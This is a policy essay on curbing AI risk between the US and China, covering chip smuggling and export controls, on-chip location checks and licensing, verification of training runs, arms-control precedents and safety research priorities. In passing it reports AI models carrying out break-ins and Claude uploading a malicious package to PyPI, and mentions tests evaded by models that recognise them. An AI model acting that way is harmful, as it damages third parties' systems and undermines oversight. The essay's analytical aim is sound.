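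The best-known suspect in chip smuggling is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put the company and six affiliates on the Entity List in November, so suppliers now need a licence to sell them American technology. In May, the Senate had voted unanimously for a programme to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Smugglers need the help of many people, so rewards could lead some of them to report smuggling that customs inspections miss.

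China also makes its own chips, but with difficulty. Its main chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to expose each wafer several times with older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. The approvals his department later granted in six months came to more than four times that number. James nevertheless reports that domestic chips led the Chinese market by August 2026, helped by the shortage of foreign ones.

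The evidence that chip controls have held back Chinese models is mixed. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money, and the large American advantage in computing power also suggests that the controls hurt. But the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about as long in October 2026 as they did on average from 2023 to 2025, so four years of controls have not visibly widened the gap.

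Part of the explanation is that a developer short of chips has more reason to use them well, and distillation gives it another way around the shortage. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted for China to comply with the first American controls. The lag might have closed completely without the controls, but the evidence that they reduce the number of chips in China is much stronger than the evidence that they delay its best models.

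### Checking customers

A cloud provider can see who pays for its chips, which offers a way to control rented computing power. The provider would first establish a customer's legal identity and ultimate owner, then add up the customer's use across linked accounts and data centres. If the total passed a threshold, the provider would ask what the chips were for and apply for a licence, report the customer or refuse the order. It would have to repeat the check when ownership or use changed.

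The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate the direct and indirect ownership of Chinese customers. A customer can still use a front company or split its order between unrelated providers. Providers also lose money when they turn customers away. Regulators would find split orders more easily if providers reported large customers to one authority.

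Providers can run these checks without reading customers' data. A large training run can be recognized because thousands of chips work at nearly full power for weeks and constantly exchange results. Using a finished model involves less communication between servers, so providers can often distinguish it from training. But they can't tell from power use whether a customer is training a medical model or one for designing weapons.

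### Checking where a chip is

Location checks work by measuring how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it straight back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time, t.
4. Since nothing travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than ct/2, where c is the speed of light.

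If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the island at China's southern end, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there or further north in China. A smuggler can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip seem further away. Signals travel slower than light in a vacuum and take indirect routes, so the servers must be fairly close to the chips for the result to be useful.

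Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated this location check on H100s. It could work through software on existing chips, but it has gaps. A thief who extracts the secret key can answer from a different device near the server. An owner can also disconnect a chip, which hides where it went, although a thousand chips going offline together would be suspicious. Most importantly, a chip in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it, so location checks need to be combined with customer checks.

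The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would require location verification on exported chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would then spend up to a year studying further measures, including tamper protection and ways to verify what a chip is doing. Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill expressly rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The bill would thus help the authorities find a smuggled chip, but it would not stop the smuggler from using it.

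### Limits built into the chip

Stronger proposals would have the hardware itself enforce a limit. In 2024, researchers at RAND described a licensing scheme in which a chip counts its own operations. The owner buys a licence for a set number of operations, which the issuer signs with a key that only it holds. When those run out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads another licence. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about a month at full use. The issuer could refuse to renew a missing chip's licence, so a smuggled chip would soon stop working.

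RAND's researchers also described chips that exchange data at full speed only within a small fixed group. Such chips could run finished models for customers, but they would be very inefficient for a training run that needed thousands of them. In a third type of scheme, the chip keeps a signed record of its work but does not limit what it can do. An inspector can later compare the record with the developer's account, which would be most useful under an agreement between states.

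All of these designs depend on the security of the hardware. Someone who broke the licensing scheme could free every chip from control, and someone who stole the issuer's key might be able to shut chips down. Governments would also have to trust the issuer, which would be hard for a rival. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. The company denied there were any. The controls would also take years to have much effect, because they wouldn't cover the millions of chips already sold.

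### Does slowing a rival reduce the risk?

None of these controls makes an unsafe model safe or a careless developer more careful. A careless developer that is short of computing power may decide that tests and monitoring are the easiest things to cut. No public evidence shows how often this happens.

The earlier example of a developer choosing how capable a system to build shows what is at stake. With a danger of a per unit of capability and a cost parameter of c, the risk it accepts works out at

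a / (2(a + c)).

With a = c = 1, the risk is 25%. If controls double c, the developer builds a less capable system and the risk falls to about 17%, even though the developer takes no extra care. But if the shortage also leads it to drop precautions, so that a doubles too, the risk returns to 25%. Chip controls therefore make this developer safer only if c grows more than a.

Chip controls could also undo their own benefit by increasing hostility. In the race model with public capabilities, a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 give an 80% risk of disaster. If controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the risk would still be 80%, because it depends only on their ratio. Greater enmity can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Beijing certainly resents the controls. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports its reaction in July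 to the three bills. Even so, the controls have not made talks impossible. On the day the remote-access rule came out, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

A bigger problem is that an American company's closest competitors are other American companies, and export controls don't widen the gap between them. A longer lead over China therefore won't make American developers more careful unless a law or an agreement keeps them from using the extra time to race each other.

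Supporters of the controls can reply that even a limited delay is valuable because it would give researchers longer to work out how to make the next model safe. A 12-month lead, the low end of Anthropic's estimate, would allow much more software repair than the present lead, although it may not be long enough to prepare for an engineered pandemic. A lead would also make slowing down less risky for American developers, which weakens the most common argument against it.

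The American government could also use chips to bargain for safety measures. It could offer H200s to a Chinese company on condition that outside experts test the company's models, or offer the Chinese government more chips in return for limits that both sides can check. So far it has used licences mainly for trade and national security. The offer is losing value because China is making more of its own chips and has restricted imports of American ones, so an American government that wants safety concessions would do better to ask for them soon.

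## Can rival states agree on limits and check them?

If the United States gave China chips in return for safety measures, it would need to know whether China was keeping the agreement. China would want the same assurance about American companies. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit that the other can check.

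### From Washington to Shenzhen

The talks resulted from Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterward the governments published nearly identical texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

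Even these short texts allowed different accounts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, however, calls it AI.

More importantly, neither government has explained what counts as an incident. In mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the United States would have had to report the malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI. A government can also report only what it knows, and Anthropic took months to find one of its own incidents. The channel therefore depends on national laws that make companies report quickly.

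Most of what the public knows about the dialogue's agenda comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent. He has said that it could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

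Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks. In the longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), Trump lists farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for cooperation.

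Neither Chinese account mentions military AI. The claim that the two leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. A narrower understanding from November 2024 has firmer support, because both governments' written accounts of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi could put the newer understanding in writing when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though AsiaOne mentions that meeting mainly in connection with tariffs.

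The talks could also fail for bureaucratic reasons. When the US and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow through, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, point out that China hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda.

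### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025, neither of which can make binding rules. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), all 193 member states were invited to the dialogue's first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026, and the panel's first report was available for the discussion.

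China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, but the United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected central control by international bodies. A year later, several leaders called for restraint in their UN speeches. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want international lawyers to start work on regulation urgently.

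The panel may still matter. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will have trouble agreeing on limits, and they may trust a report by experts from many countries more than one from a rival's laboratory.

### Four ways to set a limit

| Proposal | What it forbids | Threshold | Inspection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ operations, with monitoring from 10²² | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, inspections of suspicious sites | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
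| An agency like the nuclear inspectorate | Frontier development outside its standards | Computing power or ability | Audits and visits | In one version, loss of trade |
| Red lines | Particular abilities or uses | An ability or action that negotiators define | Mostly tests of models | Left to negotiators |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A bid for dominance through AI | Each rival's own judgement | Spying | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks |

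The strictest of these comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a declared site. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

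The limit on chips is low enough to make small hidden clusters fairly harmless for now, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. But better algorithms would gradually make 10²⁴ operations dangerous, so the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check. The research ban is the draft's weakest part, because a few researchers can work out an idea without a data centre. MIRI thinks the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025 and acknowledges that governments lacked the political will.

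OpenAI's leaders suggested a less restrictive approach in 2023. They wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to audit any AI project above a certain size or ability. That year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an agency that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell chips to them. Members could impose this penalty without a vote in the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. The penalty would work poorly against China or the United States, because other countries depend heavily on trade with both.

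Advocates of red lines want governments to prohibit only what nearly everybody fears. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and governments have not reached one. Red lines are easy to endorse because they barely restrict a developer until its model approaches one. But enforcing them requires reliable tests of what a model can or will do, and the break-ins by Claude models showed how much the best existing tests can miss.

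*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, relies on deterrence rather than agreement. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance would spy on the project and quietly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centres. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. They expect each side to hold back because it knows the other can respond this way.

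A saboteur has to strike after a project looks dangerous enough to justify the risk of war but before the developer finishes the model and copies its weights. Nobody knows how to recognise that moment. The best American models are so close in capability that stopping one company might achieve little. Sabotage can also make the target more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger secret programme, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack had prompted it.

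The threat of sabotage might do more good alongside an agreement. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, since they could show its rivals that there is nothing to attack. But sabotage on its own would leave each side unsure what the other was doing and give both a strong incentive to hide their work.

### How good must the checks be?

Suppose that a state expects a payoff R if both sides keep an agreement, G if it cheats unnoticed, and P if the other side catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance q of getting caught satisfies

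q > (G − R)/(G − P).

In the earlier game between two equally able developers, racing became tempting when enmity was 0.5 and racing had a 20% chance of ending in disaster. In that case, R was 0.75 and G was 0.80. If the only penalty is that the other side starts racing too, P is 0.60, and a 25% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating.

Hostile governments need much better checks. If each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, the required chance of detecting cheating is 95% when racing carries a 5% risk of disaster, 75% when the risk is 20%, and 33% when it is 40%. How reliable their inspections must be therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is.

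Timing matters as much as the chance of detection. If inspectors catch a cheater so late that it keeps most of its head start, P is nearly as large as G. In the first example, once P reaches 0.75, even certain detection won't deter cheating. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. On the assumptions used here, that holds only if each can catch the other early enough, or if racing is dangerous enough to deter both anyway.

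### From chips to training runs

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Each country would declare how many it had and where they were, and inspectors would compare this with records from the factories, memory suppliers and sellers. The main difficulty is counting the chips that already exist. If a country had a million chips and the count was off by 2%, it could be hiding 20,000, which could exceed MIRI's limit in under two days. As China produces more chips, inspectors would also need to work inside Chinese factories, because customs records can't replace inspections there.

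Next, inspectors would visit the declared data centres. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips on the list is missing and inspectors look for m of them at random, their chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If 1% of a data centre's chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone, and this hardly changes whether the data centre should have 100,000 chips or a million. Satellites and electricity records can help find large undeclared sites, but not small ones.

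Inspectors cannot learn what chips are doing by counting them. The following method, based on a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, might let them check a training run without exposing the developer's secrets.

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data used between them.
2. It gives inspectors a *hash* of each saved file. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains.
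3. Logs from the chips themselves link the saved files to the hardware and show how long each chip was busy.
4. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random. A sealed computer, which both sides have examined, repeats that part of the training.
5. The sealed computer reports only whether the result matches the next saved file.

The sampling formula applies here as well. If the developer faked 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 intervals chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. In a run with 6,000 intervals, this adds 1% to the computation. The check has to allow small differences, because two runs of the same calculation on AI chips don't always give the same numbers. A cheater would try to keep the fakes within that margin.

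An accurate record of one training run also doesn't rule out a second, secret run on the same chips, so inspectors have to account for all of each chip's working time. This has become harder as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the run writing answers, which can look from outside like serving customers.

The last source of information is the many skilled staff a frontier training run needs. Any of them might report a violation, and inspectors could interview them privately. Intelligence services would keep trying to recruit them whatever the agreement said. But whistleblowers need somewhere safe to go, and a Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would take a far greater risk than an American who did the same.

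| Layer | Ready now | Needs research | What exposes a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Factory and sales records, location checks on some chips | Tamper-proof identities, a reliable count of older and smuggled chips | More chips delivered than declared |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits, satellite images, electricity records | Seals and sensors that work between visits | Missing chips, or heavy power use at an undeclared site |
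| Checking training runs | Hashes, reruns on a small scale | Secure chip logs, network monitors, the sealed computer | Results that don't match, or unexplained working time |
| People and intelligence | Spying, interviews, rewards for informants | Safe ways to report from closed countries | A colleague, a defector or an intercepted message |

Two studies from 2025 reached cautiously hopeful conclusions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance in projects that use thousands of advanced chips: one that relies on security features inside the chips, two that rely on separate monitoring devices and three that rely on people. States could eventually combine these, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested against attack. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben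 Harack and colleagues found that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances, some with existing technology and others after a large investment in equipment in or around data centres.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident, arguing that developers can work under limits that outsiders can verify and audit. This is plausible within a few years for declared data centres, but much less certain for small undeclared sites.

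Several imperfect detection methods can together make cheating risky. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, together they have a 78% chance. That would deter hostile governments that see a 20% risk in racing, but not those that see only 5%. The combined figure also depends on the methods failing independently. If all three relied on the same informant, using them together would improve detection only a little.

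### Asilomar and the Soviet programme

In July 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. About 140 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Scientists still cite Asilomar as proof that a field can govern itself.

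The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. A month after the meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, prohibiting countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

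Soviet leaders had already begun a major expansion of their weapons programme. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and used the new genetic methods to try to make germs more resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some leading American scientists later found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

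The precautions agreed at Asilomar may well have prevented accidents in the laboratories that adopted them, but they had no effect on the Soviet government, which wanted weapons. AI safety researchers are in a similar position today, except that biologists outside the Soviet Union didn't know about the weapons work they were failing to prevent.

The lack of inspection also hurt the countries that complied with the convention. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but many people in the Soviet programme believed it was secretly continuing. Inspectors could have given them evidence that it wasn't. But inspection might not have caught the Soviet Union, because a factory can use the same tanks for vaccines and for anthrax. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

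Sceptics of AI inspections object that, as in biology, the work can be hidden and the equipment has many innocent uses. Large training runs are hard to hide, so they seem easier to inspect than biological work. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is much more like biology, because a small group can do it in private with such equipment.

### Counting missiles

Nuclear treaties relied on objects that are hard to hide. Under their first big nuclear agreement, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under the stricter 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

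The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its inspections show how a country can prove a number without revealing a design. The two sides exchanged lists that gave every missile its own identification number. Inspectors arrived at short notice and chose a base. The hosts then told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose with the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them but not see what they looked like. Each side could check only a small sample, with up to 18 inspections a year, but the other side couldn't predict which missile it would choose.

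The sealed computer in the AI scheme has the same purpose as those covers but is far more complicated. Anyone can see that a cover hides only one warhead, whereas both countries would need experts to check every part of the computer and its software for tampering.

Successful inspections did not preserve New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Still, the inspections had given each side nearly a decade of reliable information about the other's forces.

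The IAEA's inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries declared, and before 1991 they missed most of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, some of it close to buildings they were visiting. The agency then gained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them. In 1992 it found evidence that North Korea was cheating, because plutonium samples didn't match the government's account, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would need inspectors who can go to undeclared sites, and governments that have already decided what to do if the inspectors find a violation.

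### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can fairly say that a state would gain more by cheating on AI limits than on missile limits. A few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the nuclear balance, but one successful secret AI project might decide the balance of power. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) accepts that any agreement would have this weakness and proposes that states publicly commit to punishing a cheater by more than it gained. In the first example above, a punishment that cut P from 0.60 to 0.30 would lower the required chance of detection from 25% to 10%.

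Such a threat is credible only while somebody can carry it out, and a cheater with superintelligent AI might be too strong to punish. Manheim suggests the commitment would also show a future AI how people wanted it to remedy the violation that created it. This is speculative, and it wouldn't help if the AI obeyed the cheater. In practice, the parties to the agreement have to detect the cheater's project before it succeeds.

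Speed is an even more immediate problem. Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for biological weapons without reaching an agreement, while the best AI models can improve a great deal in six months. But negotiations can move quickly when leaders want a result and leave out whatever they can't check. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to conclude a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They let underground tests continue because they had argued for years about how to inspect them. New START was signed about a year after talks began.

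Using the same approach, the United States and China could begin with chip declarations, visits to the largest data centres and prompt reports of serious incidents, none of which requires the sealed computer. Engineers could develop that computer in the meantime, but they would have to start before the governments agreed to use it, because otherwise it would not be ready until years after the agreement.

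Some sceptics also doubt that countries with unequal power can agree. Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that arms control has succeeded only between equals and that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. But Washington is already talking to Beijing, and the claim about equals is too strong. The 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and most countries have accepted a treaty that lets only five keep nuclear weapons. Still, a country that is behind has reason to suspect that a freeze is meant to keep it behind, so China may want something in return, such as chips or access to American models.

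Third parties would at first be a smaller problem than they might seem. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI systems they had identified, and China about 15%. An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the systems able to train a frontier model, and together they have enough influence over the chip supply to pressure almost everyone else. Their leverage would shrink as efficiency improved and chips spread. It also wouldn't stop people who had already downloaded a dangerous model from using it, so the agreement would have to prevent developers from publishing such models as well as from training them in secret.

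## Can technical work make governance easier?

An agreement that relies on the sealed computer can't work until engineers build the computer. Research can also give governments a test to write into a rule, evidence that a danger is real, or a safer replacement for something they want to ban.

### Tests that trigger a rule

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards off, averaged 63%. Anthropic's framework required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, so it released it with extra filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the weights. The trial was small, and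 a good plan is still far from a weapon, but the result influenced how Anthropic released the model.

A company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic later did. Laws are harder to change. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", so better published tests can make this requirement stricter without a new vote. The Commission can also consider test results when it decides whether to designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk.

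A reliable test of a model's abilities would also be a better basis for legislation than a computing threshold, because the law could then cover an efficient but dangerous model and exempt a large but harmless one. Somebody would still need the authority to act on the result, and the British and American governments lacked that authority when their testers examined Kimi K3.

### Demonstrations in the White House

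Anthropic had hired the biochemist Rocco Casagrande to test Claude. In the spring of 2023, according to Bloomberg, he took a dozen test tubes into a meeting with White House officials. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. That October, President Biden signed an order that told agencies to set up screening of synthetic DNA purchases and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

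Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that they had alarmed him. This is good evidence that demonstrations affected Biden's attitude, but it doesn't show that the order would have been weaker without them. The effect also depended on who was president, since Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

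Trump's own position has since changed. He signed his order on oversight of powerful models in June 2026, two months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release. In October, after a summer of break-ins by AI models, the US government's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the force commissioned a study of AI's risks and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. The timing suggests that these events influenced the administration, but doesn't prove it.

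### Did substitutes make the ozone treaty possible?

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, might destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Three years later the US Congress banned CFCs in spray cans, which pumps could replace cheaply. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, and when American regulators proposed capping other uses in 1980, industry blocked the proposal.

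Governments agreed on much more in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and production of ozone-destroying chemicals has since fallen by 99%, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). A popular explanation is that industry already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

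Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this explanation by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes for CFCs. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, but companies had stopped developing them around 1981. The companies expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, patents rose by about 400% relative to a comparison group of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second statistical method put the rise at 135%. The increase was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as the protocol was signed.

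So the basic inventions came before the treaty, but much of the work needed to use them came afterwards. Engineers had to find affordable ways to make the molecules, test them for toxicity, and redesign equipment. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a chemist who had worked mainly on petroleum and was developing a solvent to replace CFCs.

The original treaty required only a 50% cut by 1998. As substitutes improved, governments strengthened it in 1990 and 1992 to require a complete phase-out. As a hypothetical example of how this can work, suppose a safeguard costs 10% of the revenue from each product that uses it, and legislators will accept a total cost of 4% of revenue across all products. They can require it on 40% of products. If companies halve the cost, legislators can require it on 80% of products with the same political support, and once the cost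 falls to 4%, they can require it on all of them.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that regulation offered the company a better market for new chemicals. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which protected companies that complied from cheaper competitors abroad.

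For AI, the closest match is filtering text about biological weapons out of training data, which is already cheap enough for a government to require. No comparable filter exists yet for hacking, so requiring one now would in practice ban capable open-weight models.

AI is also a harder case than CFCs because the product keeps changing. A method that makes this year's model safe may fail on the next, whereas a new coolant had to do the same job as the old one. Developers in a close race may also cut corners even when safety is cheap, because winning could bring them far more power than a refrigerator company could have gained by continuing to use CFCs.

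### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on what safety researchers should work on. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Casper, Mindermann, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Casper took this role although he had said he would probably halt research on aligning superintelligence.

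Contributors worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from universities and from government bodies in Britain, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. All took part as individuals, so their employers have promised nothing. The list includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, Mistral or xAI, or from CAISI, the American government's testing body.

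The first two columns of the table summarise the research priorities. The third gives a possible rule that each line of research could make more practical.

| Policy area | Research priorities | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of hacking ability, faster patching | Early access for defenders before release |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Trials of how much a model helps an attacker, data filters, screening of DNA orders | A limit on how much help a released model may give |
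| Child safety | Filters for abuse material, safeguards that survive modification | Mandatory filtering and common labels |
| Mental health | Tests for models that reinforce harmful beliefs, trials with real users | Gradual release, as with new medicines |
| AI agents in the economy | Closed environments, defences against planted instructions, ways to identify agents | A traceable owner for every agent |
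| Open-weight models | Deliberate retraining for harm, lasting removal of dangerous knowledge | A tampering test before publication |
| Loss of control | Tests that work on models that recognise them, checks on AI that supervises AI | Reports on the most capable internal systems |

In child safety, Casper and Mindermann consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. For open-weight models, the methods themselves are still weak. Whether governance or research limits safety work more therefore depends on the area.

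The contributors nevertheless agree that technical solutions alone will be "far from sufficient". They note that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies use those methods. Their agreement is significant because they are technical researchers, and the document was meant to attract money to their own field.

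### Sharing safety without sharing capabilities

The Consensus treats much safety research as something rivals can share with little downside. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true. Joint work might advance AI everywhere (RLHF is an example of this danger), help the rival catch up, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden weakness.

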